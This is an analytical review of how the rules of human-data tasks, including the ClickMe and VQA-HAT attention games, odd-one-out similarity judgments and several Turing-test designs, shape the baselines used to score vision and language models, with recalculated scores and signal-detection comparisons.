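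This shows that ClickMe players painted parts that help both people and VGG16. It doesn't isolate the effect of the game, because SALICON and ClickMe also gave people different tasks. SALICON's viewers had no object to identify, so they had no reason to favor the parts that would identify it. People who outlined the informative parts without time pressure or points might have produced maps just as useful as ClickMe's. The test also measures whether a part is enough for a quick decision. A zebra's face may be enough to show that the picture contains an animal, but people who see the whole zebra may rely on its stripes.

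### What 63% of the human score means

Linsley and colleagues scored a network by correlating its maps with players' maps and dividing by the correlation between players. To measure agreement between players, they blurred two players' maps of the same photograph and calculated their rank correlation. The average over 10,000 photographs was 0.58, so a network with a correlation of 0.58 would score 100%. They call this score the fraction of variability in human maps that a network explains, although it is a ratio of two correlations.

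They also paired maps of unrelated photographs, such as one player's map of a truck and another's map of a bird. These correlated at 0.18 on average, probably because photographers tend to put the object near the middle. On the published scale, a map of the wrong photograph therefore earns

0.18 / 0.58 = 31%

The researchers used the 0.18 to test whether a network's match was better than chance, but they did not subtract it from the scores. A network they had trained only to recognize objects scored 63%, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.365. To put unrelated maps at 0% and agreement between players at 100%, we can calculate

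(0.365 − 0.18) / (0.58 − 0.18) = 46%

So the network's score is a little under halfway from the score of an unrelated map to that of another player's map. The table applies the same correction to the scores on the researchers' final test images. The last three rows are all ResNet-50 networks with added components that direct their attention.

| Network (2018) | Images misclassified | Published score | Score after subtracting the null baseline |
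|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 64% | 44% | 18% |
| With attention, trained on object names only | 54% | 64% | 48% |
| With attention, also trained on boxes around the painted areas | 58% | 76% | 66% |
| With attention, also trained on ClickMe maps | 49% | 89% | 83% |

The correction lowers every score and widens the relative gaps between them, but doesn't change their order. The published score of the network that learned from ClickMe maps is twice that of the standard ResNet-50, and its corrected score is more than four times as high. The correction is approximate, because networks produce smoother or more scattered maps than people do and so may match players' maps of unrelated photographs more or less often. It would be better to calculate a separate null baseline for each network by comparing its maps with players' maps of other photographs.

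For the third row, the researchers drew a rectangle around each painted area, discarding the detail inside, and trained a network on the rectangles. Its match with the players' maps rose from 64% to 76%, even though it misclassified more images. Much of a high score can therefore come from locating the right general area. But the network trained on the detailed maps had both the best match and the fewest errors, so whatever effect the game has on the maps, their detail helps a network recognize objects.

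### From ClickMe scores to claims about alignment

Fel and colleagues relied heavily on ClickMe for their 2022 claim that networks become less aligned with people as they become more accurate. They measured how strongly a small change in each pixel affects a network's output, and compared this map with the average ClickMe map of the same photograph. DenseNet121 matched best of the 84 networks, at 38% of the human score. ConvNext, the most accurate network, recognized 85.8% of images but scored only 22%, the same as a network that recognized 63%.

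These percentages are not on the same scale as those from 2018. Fel and colleagues repeatedly split the players into random halves and correlated the halves' average maps, which gave a human agreement of 0.66 instead of 0.58. They also calculated the networks' maps differently. Since half of the networks did no better than the average ClickMe map, small differences between networks near that level may be weak evidence about the features they use.

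ClickMe is also a poor measure of how much people use context. Fel and colleagues note that people selected less of the background than networks did and focused more on parts of objects. But a ClickMe player who has 7 seconds to reveal a boat has little reason to paint the sea. If more accurate networks use the background more, their scores will fall whether or not people use it too. The decline in alignment may still be real, but a game that deducts points for painting the background is a poor way to establish it.

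Fel and colleagues found the same trade-off with Clicktionary maps and with their timed animal-spotting experiment, in which 199 people saw partly hidden photographs. The three datasets have a lot in common, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than three independent results would be. Both games reward quick recognition, and the researchers used Clicktionary maps to choose which parts of the photographs to reveal in the experiment. None of the three datasets could show that people rely on parts of an image that the game players seldom painted.

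The paper also introduces the neural harmonizer, a training method that pushes a network's maps toward ClickMe maps. For each training image, the method calculates the network's map and shrinks it and the ClickMe map to several sizes, so that the network doesn't have to match individual pixels. It then puts both maps on a common scale and drops the values below average. The difference between the maps is added to the usual penalty for misclassifying the image:

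total penalty = classification error + weight × difference between the maps

A vision transformer, one of the networks trained this way, went from 28.7% to 72.6% of the human score on photographs outside its training set, and its accuracy improved by 4%. However, a network trained on ClickMe maps also learns any effect the game had on those maps. The transformer's higher score shows that it can predict where ClickMe players paint, but does not establish that it recognizes objects as people do.

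The choice of network map also affects the result. When Fel and colleagues used the transformer's internal attention weights instead of its sensitivity to each pixel, the harmonized and ordinary versions had almost identical correlations with ClickMe, at 0.38 and 0.393. The researchers think the harmonizer changes how the network uses visual information but not where it attends.

Including harmonized networks also makes the three human datasets appear to agree more. Fel and colleagues checked, with and without those networks, whether networks that scored well on one dataset scored well on the others.

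| Pair of human datasets | Correlation without harmonized networks | Correlation with them |
|---|---|---|
| ClickMe and Clicktionary | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| ClickMe and rapid recognition | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| Clicktionary and rapid recognition | 0.21 (could be chance) | 0.53 |

The harmonized networks score high on all three datasets, so a handful of them can raise every correlation. Fel and colleagues reasonably take the increase as evidence that the harmonizer brought networks closer to people in general, especially as its training did not include the rapid-recognition data. But the figures without harmonized networks are the better test of whether the datasets rank ordinary networks alike. In those figures, the two games agree fairly well, while a network's Clicktionary score barely predicts its score on rapid recognition. This may be because the games measure where people find useful features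 and the experiment measures how they turn those features into a decision, which would make them different constructs.

*Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) extends the claim of a trade-off. It reports that networks' alignment with the vision of primates, including people, has leveled off or worsened on three benchmarks as the networks have reached or passed human accuracy.

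ClickMe was still used as a benchmark in 2026. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) trained image models on different mixtures of two goals, naming the object and learning what images generally look like. They tested the models on six human baselines, including ClickMe, where they divided the models' scores by the agreement between people so that 1 was the human ceiling. They call the ClickMe maps a "direct measure" of the visual evidence people rely on, and say that participants clicked on the regions they found informative. Their description leaves out the timer, the points and the network partner.

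This omission could affect their interpretation of the result. The best match with ClickMe came from a model with 30% of the weight on learning what images look like, while the best mixtures on the other five baselines had 50% to 80%. Chang Ortega and colleagues suggest that people attend selectively to features that separate categories, but note that they arrived at this explanation after seeing the results. The game's rules could also explain the result, because ClickMe pays players to find such features. The model at 30% also had more concentrated maps than the one trained only to name objects, which would help it match maps from a game that encourages compact painting. The paper's main conclusion is safer, because a mixture of the two goals beat either one alone on all six baselines.

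### Paying people to unblur an image

In *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016) collected the VQA-HAT dataset by paying online workers instead of awarding them points. They gave the workers a blurred photograph and a question about it, such as how many players were visible. The workers rubbed the image with the cursor to sharpen the parts that would help answer the question, and an area became sharper the more they rubbed it.

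The researchers tried three versions of the task. In the first, workers saw the blurred image and the question, and typed an answer. They often explored widely but stopped too soon. Someone who had uncovered two players might answer "2" and never find the third. In the second version, workers also saw the correct answer and had to sharpen as little of the image as possible while still making it clear enough for another person to answer the question. In the third, they saw the original sharp photograph as well.

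Das and colleagues compared the versions by showing the partly sharpened images to a second group of people, who answered the questions. If the first group had revealed too little, the second group would get more answers wrong.

| What the first group saw | Accuracy of the second group |
|---|---|
| Blurred image and question | 75.2% |
| Blurred image, question and answer | 78.7% |
| Blurred image, question, answer and original image | 71.2% |
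| (Second group saw the full image) | 80.0% |

The version that gave workers the most information produced the least useful maps. Das and colleagues think this is because workers found it unnatural to look at a sharp photograph and imagine what someone without it would need. They chose the second version for the full dataset because people could answer almost as well with its maps as with the full image. They give no margins of error for these figures, so the smaller differences are less certain.

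Giving workers the answer also changed their task. In the first version, they had to look for the answer, so their maps include the search. In the second, they already knew the answer and were choosing evidence for someone else, much like a ClickMe player who can see the object's name. The first version's maps did worse in the test, but its task is closer to that of a question-answering model, which also has to find the answer itself.

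Showing the revealed regions to new people is a valuable check because it relies on people's performance rather than the first group's opinion of what matters. But it only detects maps that reveal too little. A worker who sharpened the entire image would pass with the full 80%. Das and colleagues recognize this problem. If a cat is enough to answer a question about which animal is in the picture, any larger area that contains the cat is enough too. Finding the smallest sufficient area doesn't solve the problem, because people can usually still answer when random pixels are blacked out.

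Pay helped to limit how much workers revealed, because they earned money for each completed task and so had a reason to finish quickly and sharpen few areas. Das and colleagues consider this an advantage, and the second group's accuracy suggests that workers did not sharpen too little on average. But Das and colleagues did not vary the pay, so the size of its effect is unknown. A worker in a hurry may also sharpen the first adequate piece of evidence and leave out others that people would normally consult. Careless rubbing causes the opposite error of sharpening irrelevant regions, and *A Framework for Generating Artificial Datasets to Validate Absolute and Relative Position* (2025) notes that this adds noise to the maps.

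Eye tracking avoids the incentive to rub as little as possible. *Attention in Reasoning* (2022) reports eye-tracking data from 20 paid participants answering questions about images. The researchers collected the data partly because they doubted that mouse-based maps fully capture attention during reasoning, and they made separate maps for correct and incorrect answers. VQA-HAT cannot support that comparison because its workers already had the answer.

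The conclusion people drew from VQA-HAT depended on how they handled the center of the image. Das and colleagues compared its maps with those of question-answering models from 2015 and 2016 and with those of a 2009 saliency model based on free viewing. Agreement between people was 0.623. The saliency model scored 0.497 and the best question-answering model scored 0.264. A model with no access to the question thus seemed to match people better than models built to answer it.

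However, a plain map of the center correlated with the human maps at 0.458, so it too would have beaten every question-answering model. Das and colleagues then removed all the human maps that correlated positively with the center. On the remaining maps, the best question-answering model scored 0.114 and the saliency model −0.063, reversing their order. This control is severe because it keeps only the cases where favoring the center lowers a model's score, and the saliency model's maps correlated with the center at 0.877. Still, it shows that the saliency model's lead came from favoring the center of the image and had little to do with the questions. The question-answering models also lost more than half of their score, so even the best of them did not match people closely.

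## How the form of the question changes judgments of similarity

Similarity judgments help researchers study how an image model organizes what it finds in pictures. The model represents each picture as a long list of numbers, and two pictures count as similar if their lists are close. Researchers can't read such a list from a person's mind, but they can ask people which things seem alike. If people find a wolf more like a dog than a chair, researchers can check whether the model's list for the wolf is also closer to its list for the dog than to its list for the chair. Kriegeskorte and Mur (2012) add in *Inverse MDS* that people choose which properties matter when they make these judgments, so researchers don't have to decide in advance whether to ask about size, color or use.

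### Rating, arranging and picking the odd one out

The most direct method is to show people two items and ask them to rate how similar they are. In one dataset that Muttenthaler and colleagues used in 2025, people rated pairs of images from 0 (no similarity) to 10 (high similarity). Researchers average the ratings for each pair and enter the averages in a similarity matrix, a table with a row and a column for every item. They then build a matching table from the model's lists of numbers and correlate the two.

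Researchers who use similarity ratings assume that people know how similar two things seem to them, and that one person's 7 means the same as another's. If one person only uses 4 to 6 and another uses the whole scale, the second has more influence on the average. Kriegeskorte and Mur point out that a person's own scale may also drift during a session, because earlier ratings are no longer visible. Sessions can be long, since rating every pair of *n* items takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 ratings, which is 45 for 10 items and 4,950 for 100.

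Ratings have the advantage that a language model can give them too, so researchers don't need access to its internal numbers. *A Flexible Method for Behaviorally Measuring Alignment Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Ogg, Bose and colleagues, 2024) compared word-pair ratings from GPT-4o and other models with ratings from eight people who had each judged 2,211 pairs. In the image experiments, however, the models rated pairs while the human baseline came from odd-one-out choices, so any mismatch partly reflects the difference between the tasks.

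In an arrangement task, people drag images around a screen and put similar ones close together. The distances between images go into the matrix, so each move records many judgments at once. People don't have to choose numbers, but they still have to judge degrees of similarity, because twice the distance counts as twice the difference. Two dimensions may also be too few to show all the similarities people see. For example, someone might want to put a toy truck beside both the dolls and the real trucks, but can't if those two groups are far apart.

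In Kriegeskorte and Mur's multi-arrangement method, people arrange all the items on a screen by similarity, then arrange smaller sets of them. Faces that had to share the first screen with furniture and vegetables can then spread across a whole screen. Because people spread the smaller sets out by different amounts, the method combines the arrangements using only the ratios between distances. This assumes that the relative similarities of the faces stay the same when the other items are removed.

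When people pick the odd one out of three images, they don't have to rate how similar the images are on a scale. The largest collection of these judgments is THINGS, which covers 1,854 everyday objects. *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* reports 4.70 million judgments, while the objects can form 1.06 billion different sets of three.

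To make a matrix from such choices, *From photos to sketches* counted how often people kept a pair together. If a dog and a wolf appear with 20 different third objects, and people reject the third object 18 times, the pair's similarity is 0.9. In THINGS, each pair appears only about eight times on average, so researchers fit a statistical model to fill the gaps. Researchers can also score an AI model directly, without a matrix. They find which two of the three images have the closest lists of numbers, treat the remaining image as the model's choice, and count how often it matches a person's.

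The odd-one-out task also relies on assumptions. *VICE* (2022), which presents one of these statistical models, notes that pooling answers from many people is justified if they all share the same mental representations. The analysis in *Ordinal Characterization of Similarity Judgments* (2023) applies to odd-one-out choices only if each judgment is independent of its context, so that the similarity of the dog and the wolf does not depend on which third object appears with them.

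### Why the best possible score is 67%

A model that guesses will get a third of odd-one-out questions right. The highest score a model can reach, called the noise ceiling, depends on how much people disagree. Nearly everyone would pick the candelabra from a cat, a dog and a candelabra, but a knife, a table and a candelabra have no obvious odd one out. The THINGS researchers measured this disagreement by collecting 25 answers to each of 1,000 questions. If 15 people choose the table, six the knife and four the candelabra, a model can match at most 60% of them, by answering "table". *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) reports a ceiling of 67.22% for the whole set.

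As with the ClickMe scores, a raw score is easier to interpret as a share of the distance from chance to this ceiling:

(score − 33.3%) / (67.2% − 33.3%)

The table applies this to some of the results that Muttenthaler and colleagues published in 2022.

| Source of the predictions | Raw accuracy | Share of the distance from chance to ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, trained on ImageNet | 38.3% | 15% |
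| CLIP ViT-L/14, trained on captioned images | 46.7% | 39% |
| ViT-G/14, trained on about 3 billion images | 53.9% | 61% |
| ViT-G/14, after fitting to human choices | 61.2% | 82% |
| VICE, fitted directly to human choices | 64% | 90% |

A model that always gave the most popular answer would disagree with people on one question in three, so a score of 61.2%, or disagreement on almost two in five, is fairly close to the best possible. Muttenthaler and colleagues used human choices about some objects to learn how to reweight and combine the model's numbers, then tested the result on other objects. The higher score therefore shows that the model has most of the information needed to predict people's choices, but doesn't organize objects that way without this fitting.

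Much of the disagreement seems to come from stable differences between people. *THINGS-data* estimates a ceiling of 86% for predicting a person's answer from the same person's earlier answer to the same question, compared with 68–69% across people. The 86% is probably too high, because people saw the question again after only 16 to 20 others and may have remembered their answer, but the gap is still large. The 67% is a ceiling for models that give everyone the same answer, and a model given the identity of the person answering could do better. A model that reached 67% would have learned the popular answers, which may not match how any one person organizes objects.

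The ceiling also depends on how researchers score the answers. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on an existing dataset in which people saw a word and chose which of two others was closer in meaning. The average person agreed with the majority 82% of the time, and the best language models did about as well. The researchers scored models against the majority answer, so a perfect model could have reached 100%, compared with only 67% on THINGS, where the target is each individual's answer. The word task also left people to decide what "closer" meant. Most people matched "cat" with "meow", while every model without instruction training chose "rat".

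### How the other items change the answer

Suppose people are looking at a strawberry, a red fire engine, a lime and a fourth item. The strawberry is the same color as the fire engine and is a fruit like the lime. The psychologist Amos Tversky argued that people give more weight to features that help them sort the items in front of them. As a rough version of this idea, we can give a shared feature 2 points if it divides the four items into equal groups and 1 point otherwise.

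If the fourth item is a green pear, color divides the items evenly into two red and two green, while kind divides them into three fruits and one vehicle. If the fourth item is a red bus, kind divides them evenly into two fruits and two vehicles, while color divides them into three red and one green.

| Pair | Shared feature | Similarity with a green pear present | Similarity with a red bus present |
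|---|---|---|---|
| Strawberry and fire engine | Color | 2 | 1 |
| Strawberry and lime | Kind | 1 | 2 |
| Fire engine and lime | None | 0 | 0 |

Replacing the pear with the bus changes which of the three pairs people judge most alike. A model that represents each image with one fixed list of numbers gives the same answer both times, so it agrees with people in only one of the two cases.

In *Features of Similarity*, Tversky (1977) asked people which country was most like Austria. When the options were Sweden, Poland and Hungary, 49% chose Sweden and 36% chose Hungary. When Norway replaced Poland, only 14% chose Sweden and 60% chose Hungary. Across 20 such sets of countries, the average shift was 9 percentage points.

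However, some people who would have chosen Sweden may have chosen Norway instead, without any change in how similar the countries seemed. Sweden and Norway together received 40%, compared with 49% for Sweden alone, and with 35 people in each group, chance could easily produce that difference. In *Revisiting Tversky's diagnosticity principle*, Evers and Lakens (2014) used larger groups to repeat this experiment and a similar one with faces, and found an average effect of 4.75%. When they had people rank all the options, so that adding an option couldn't draw choices away from another, the effect disappeared. Tversky had reported that the effect survived ranking, and Evers and Lakens describe another experiment that found a small effect, so the question isn't fully settled.

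Other evidence that context matters doesn't have this problem. Tversky also had people rate the similarity of neighboring countries, and they gave higher ratings when the list mixed European and American pairs than when every pair came from the same continent. He explained that being European distinguishes a pair only if some of the other pairs are not European. Goldstone, Medin and Halberstadt (1997), in *Similarity in context*, found that people could judge an item more like A than B, more like B than C, and yet more like C than A, which no fixed set of distances can produce.

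The wording of the question can also change people's judgments. In one group that Tversky studied, 67% said that West and East Germany were more similar to each other than Ceylon and Nepal were. In another group, 70% said that the two Germanys were the more different pair. People know many things that the two Germanys have in common and many that set them apart, and Tversky concluded that a question about similarity draws more attention to what they have in common than a question about difference does. This gives some reason to doubt that picking the odd one out is equivalent to picking the most similar pair, though researchers usually treat them as equivalent.

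THINGS lets people decide what kind of similarity to use. By contrast, *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes* used separate instructions for judging 190 objects by their appearance, their function or the settings they share. Each instruction defines a different kind of similarity, so a model could match one set of answers well and another badly.

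### Giving the model the context

*Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* tests whether models predict people's similarity judgments better when they also receive the context. In the original task, people saw one image surrounded by eight others and picked the two most similar to it. The researchers turned each answer into six odd-one-out questions by combining the two chosen images with each of the six rejected ones. The rejected image was the correct answer, and the central image was the context. In one example, the images showed a dog, a canoe and a horse pulling a cart. With a deer as the context, the human answer was the canoe. A model without the context grouped the two vehicles and rejected the dog.

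The researchers compared each model's original accuracy with its accuracy after two kinds of fitting to human choices. One used a fixed adjustment to the model's numbers, and the other also let the context image change how much each feature counted.

| Model | Original | Fitted without context | Fitted with context |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 53.6% | 59.0% | 65.7% |
| SigLIP | 47.1% | 58.2% | 68.2% |
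| ViT | 38.6% | 46.0% | 53.9% |

Context added roughly 7 to 10 percentage points. The paper's figure of up to 15% is a relative improvement. Context also changed the order of the models, since DINOv2 was ahead of SigLIP only without it.

These gains don't show how much context changes people's judgments, because nobody judged the same three images with and without the context. The original participants compared everything with the central image, so a model that doesn't receive that image is missing part of the question. A model could also do well by rejecting whichever image is least like the central one, even if the similarities among the three images being compared never change. The paper acknowledges a related problem, which is that its method assumes the two chosen images are more like each other than like the rejected ones, although the original task didn't require this. The results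 are better evidence that an evaluation should give models everything people saw than they are of how much context changes people's judgments.

### Whether the tasks rank models alike

*Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues, 2023) scored three versions of CLIP on all three kinds of human data. RN50 is an older type of network. The other two are larger networks of a newer type, one trained on CLIP's original data and the other on LAION-2B, a public collection. The table gives accuracy for the odd-one-out task and rank correlations for the other two kinds of data, before and after fitting the models to odd-one-out choices.

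| Human data | RN50, before | ViT original, before | ViT LAION, before | RN50, after | ViT original, after | ViT LAION, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd one out | 52.8% | 46.7% | 47.5% | 59.9% | 60.1% | 60.5% |
| Arrangement (King) | 0.386 | 0.355 | 0.292 | 0.650 | 0.638 | 0.620 |
| Arrangement (Cichy) | 0.557 | 0.363 | 0.395 | 0.721 | 0.732 | 0.735 |
| Pair ratings | 0.364 | 0.260 | 0.314 | 0.701 | 0.688 | 0.689 |

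Before fitting, RN50 came first on every dataset. After fitting, the LAION model was narrowly best on the odd-one-out task and one arrangement dataset, but worst on the other arrangement dataset, where the order of the models was reversed. The form of the question can't fully explain this, because the rankings differ between the two arrangement datasets. These datasets used different images and only 20 people each, and the differences between the fitted models are small.

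The tasks agree much better on large differences. Fitting to odd-one-out choices raised every arrangement and rating score, and nearly doubled some, so the tasks must measure much of the same thing. In their 2022 comparison of many more models, Muttenthaler and colleagues reached the same broad conclusions with odd-one-out and arrangement data. A model's training data and training goal affected its alignment, while its size and architecture made little difference. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) found that people's concepts were also consistent across feature lists and three-word comparisons. A researcher can therefore use any of these tasks to detect a large improvement, but should check a close ranking with a second task on the same images.

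## How test rules change judgments of whether a machine seems human

In a human-likeness judgment, people chat with a machine or read something it wrote, whereas people who judge which objects are alike never interact with the model their answers are used to evaluate. The usual score is the machine's pass rate, the share of judgments in which people take it for a human.

In 1950, Alan Turing proposed the best-known test of whether a machine seems human. In its three-party form, a judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine at the same time and has to pick the person. Many studies use a simpler two-party form, in which the judge chats with one partner and decides whether it is a person or a machine. In other studies, people rate single texts, such as news articles or recipes, instead of having a conversation.

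In the three-party form, judges who can't tell the difference will pick the machine as the human half the time, so 50% is a natural standard for passing. The other designs have no such standard, because their pass rates also depend on how readily judges say "human". Researchers sometimes borrow a figure from Turing, who thought that by about 2000 an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying correctly which was the machine after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) notes that this was a prediction, not his criterion for passing.

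### Telling the difference and saying "human"

Suppose the judges in a two-party test call people human 70% of the time and the machine human 50% of the time. The researchers then repeat the test but make judges more trusting, perhaps by telling them that most partners are people. Judges now call people human 90% of the time and the machine 78%, so the same machine's pass rate has risen by 28 points.

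Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the study of perception, separates judges' ability to tell two things apart from their readiness to give one of the answers. The measure of ability is called d-prime:

d-prime = z(share of people judged human) − z(share of machines judged human)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. A d-prime of 0 means judges cannot tell people from machines.

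| Framing | People judged human | Machine judged human | d-prime | Correct answers, with equal numbers of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 70% | 50% | 0.52 − 0.00 = 0.52 | 60% |
| Trusting | 90% | 78% | 1.28 − 0.77 = 0.51 | 56% |

Judges were equally good at telling people from machines under both framings, and only their willingness to say "human" changed. That change alone lowered the share of correct answers by four points, so accuracy is a poor substitute for d-prime.

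If the same judges saw a person and the machine side by side, the usual version of the theory predicts that they would pick the person about 64% of the time, giving the machine a pass rate of 36%. The same machine could therefore score 36%, 50% or 78% with judges of the same ability.

People shift their answers in this way. *Linking paranormal and conspiracy beliefs to illusory pattern perception* describes an experiment in which people looked for faces or houses in images. As the share of images containing one rose from 25% to 75%, false detections rose from 15% to 26%. Sensitivity to faces stayed the same, but sensitivity to houses was somewhat higher when targets were rare.

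A pass rate is therefore hard to interpret without the matching figure for people. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026) put AI agents into small online teams without telling the 786 human participants. Afterwards, participants labeled 52% of their AI teammates human, 32% AI and the rest "not sure". They labeled only 56% of their human teammates human. The d-prime, which measures how well participants could tell the two apart, was 0.117, not clearly different from zero.

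### "Human or Not?"

The largest two-party test was a public game. *Human or Not?* (Jannai, Meron and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 1.5 million people played the game in its first month and made over 10 million guesses. Each player chatted for two minutes with a stranger or a bot and then guessed which it was. Players took turns and had 20 seconds to write each message of up to 100 characters, so each side usually sent four or five messages.

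The bots ran on GPT-4 and other language models of the time. The designers gave them names, jobs, personalities and local news, and programmed some to make spelling mistakes or leave the chat when offended. They also delayed the replies to imitate typing.

Players guessed correctly in 68% of games. They recognized bots 60% of the time and people 73% of the time, which gives a d-prime of about 0.87. The 68% depends partly on how often the game paired two people. If every partner had been a bot, the same players would have scored 60%.

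The 73% human baseline doesn't measure how often ordinary people seem human in conversation, because the game had no rule that people should act naturally, and many pretended to be bots. Variants of "As an AI language model" were among the most common phrases in human messages. The designers had hidden players' guesses from their partners to discourage this, and they suspect the pretending would otherwise have been worse.

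Pretending to be a bot may not have lowered the baseline much. In a sample of 100,000 conversations, partners still recognized 75.3% of the people who used AI-like phrases as human. The players most often mistaken for bots used a more effective tactic, reusing replies that bots had sent them in earlier games. But the pretense also helped the bots, because when a bot's message made no sense, players often concluded that it came from a person imitating a bot badly.

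Players who wanted to prove they were human also adapted to the game by swearing, asking for things an AI would refuse to provide, or mentioning the timer on the screen. Partners recognized as human 86.7% of the people who used rude language, but only 69.2% of those who were especially polite. To identify bots, players asked their partners to spell words backwards or wrote in another language to see whether a supposed English speaker would understand.

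As with the image games, the rules affected the human data as well as the machine's score. The baseline came from self-selected players who were in a hurry and knew their partner might be a bot. Jannai and colleagues acknowledge that the game may have made players more suspicious than they would be in everyday conversation.

### A person and a machine side by side

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026, first released in 2025), Jones and Bergen had judges compare a human and a machine directly. They recruited 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 online workers. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human partner, and received no feedback between rounds.

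Each judge saw both conversations on a split screen and knew that one partner was a person and the other an AI. Both partners tried to convince the judge that they were the human. Rounds lasted up to five minutes, though judges could stop early, and the median conversation had eight messages.

The researchers gave the language models one of two prompts. In the basic prompt, they told the model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the judge it was human, and they included recent news and the game's instructions. In the persona prompt, they also told the model to act like an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. For comparison, they included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s.

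| AI partner | Pass rate with students | Pass rate with online workers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona prompt | 69% | 76% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona prompt | 45% | 65% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, basic prompt | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 28% | 42% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 17% | 25% |

Across both groups, the persona prompt raised GPT-4.5's pass rate from 36% to 73% and LLaMa's from 38% to 56%. Without it, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group.

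The choice of judges also mattered. Every AI partner passed as human more often with online workers than with students. Jones and Bergen suggest that students could use what they had in common with their human partners, such as campus lunch spots. But the students did better with nearly every kind of question, so they may simply have been better judges.

Jones and Bergen count a model as passing if judges are not significantly better than chance at picking the person. This rule is lenient when there are few games. GPT-4.5 with the basic prompt won 42% of its 76 games with online workers, which was close enough to 50% to pass. ELIZA's low scores show that the judges could detect an obvious machine, but those scores don't rule out that the judges had a modest ability to detect a better one.

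Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. Judges who couldn't tell the difference would have picked it half the time, so these judges were noticing a difference and drawing the wrong conclusion from it. *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever* (Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria, 2025) argues that a machine should never beat people at this test, and that such a result means something is wrong with the experiment. Jones and Bergen reply that people also differ in how well they match a judge's idea of a human, so a machine can match it better than most people do.

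However, Jones and Bergen chose the persona prompt and the two models after trying five prompts and seven models, while the human partners had no coaching. The researchers accept that people might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they too had played an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang.

### Changing the rules

Five minutes may be too short to expose a machine, so Jones and Bergen repeated the test with 205 online workers and a fixed 15 minutes. GPT-5, which replaced the discontinued GPT-4.5, passed 59% of the time with the persona prompt, LLaMa 56% and ELIZA 17%. LLaMa's pass rate with online workers had been 65% in the five-minute test, but chance could explain the drop. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), where people compared human and AI-written group discussions, longer discussions were not significantly easier to tell apart either.

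Rahimov and colleagues report that judges identified GPT-4 Turbo as a machine 97% of the time in an earlier test by Temtsin and colleagues, which had no time limit. They attribute the high rate to the longer conversations. But a later test without a time limit had the opposite result, so time alone probably doesn't explain it.

*Cultural Competence in Context* (Segersven and Henttonen, 2026) reports that later test, run in Finnish in May 2026 with 36 participants who each acted as both judge and human partner. Games lasted 30 to 100 minutes. The researchers expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail because models have less Finnish text to learn from and everyday Finnish differs greatly from the written language. In their final verdicts, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided.

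With so few judges, this result is also compatible with people being right about twice as often as wrong. The reasons judges gave are more informative. In 23 exchanges, judges cited colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human. They were right in two, wrong in 15 and undecided in six. The rules also gave the model some help, because the software gave it the length of the human's answer and instructed it to match.

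The Finnish test also changed who wrote the prompt. Segersven and Henttonen described the experiment to ChatGPT 5.2 and asked it to suggest instructions for a convincing imitation. It suggested a persona much like the one Jones and Bergen had used, a young adult who writes casually and sometimes forgets things. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen suggests that models can appear human but may be less able to work out how to do so. In the Finnish test, ChatGPT 5.2 was able to work this out, at least when asked.

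Rahimov and colleagues tested the same models under two sets of rules. In the simple version, judges earned a flat $0.50 and chatted with one partner for two minutes. In the enhanced version, judges had to pass a quiz on the instructions, then chatted with a person and an AI for five minutes. The judge and the human partner each earned an extra $0.50 if the judge identified both partners correctly, so the two people were working together. An off-the-shelf model passed the simple test and failed the enhanced one.

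This shows that changing the rules can reverse a verdict, but not which change was responsible, because the researchers changed the format, time, pay and human role together. The simple version also had no human partners, although judges didn't know this. Its pass rate could therefore reflect a general willingness to say "human", and d-prime can't be calculated without a pass rate for human partners.

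Having the two people cooperate is still a sensible change because it gives the human partner a reason to be recognizable, which players of "Human or Not?" did not have. *The Turing Game* (Lewandowski, Schmid and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar arrangement, in which two people try to find each other while a chatbot tries to blend in.

There is less evidence that paying judges for accuracy helps. In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (2022), people rated online self-presentations, half of them written by AI. Those who could earn a bonus did no better than those who couldn't, and telling people after each rating whether they were right made no difference.

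The wording of the question matters even when judges see both responses. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) showed people a short story with two responses to it, one written by a person and one by a GPT model. They asked some judges which response was human and others which was AI. These questions are logically equivalent, because identifying one response identifies the other. Yet with GPT-5's responses, d-prime was 0.77 when judges looked for the AI and 0.27 when they looked for the human. With GPT-4's, the figures were 1.36 and 1.10. Showing the responses side by side removes the effect of a general tendency to say "human", but the question can still affect how well people use what they see.

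### Untrained, trained and experienced judges

In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (Clark, August and colleagues, 2021), 780 online workers each read five stories, news articles or recipes and rated how likely it was that a machine had written each one. Workers were right 57.9% of the time when the machine texts came from GPT-2. With the newer GPT-3, they were right 49.9% of the time, no better than guessing. In the GPT-3 groups, workers judged about two-thirds of the texts to be human, although GPT-3 had written half of them.

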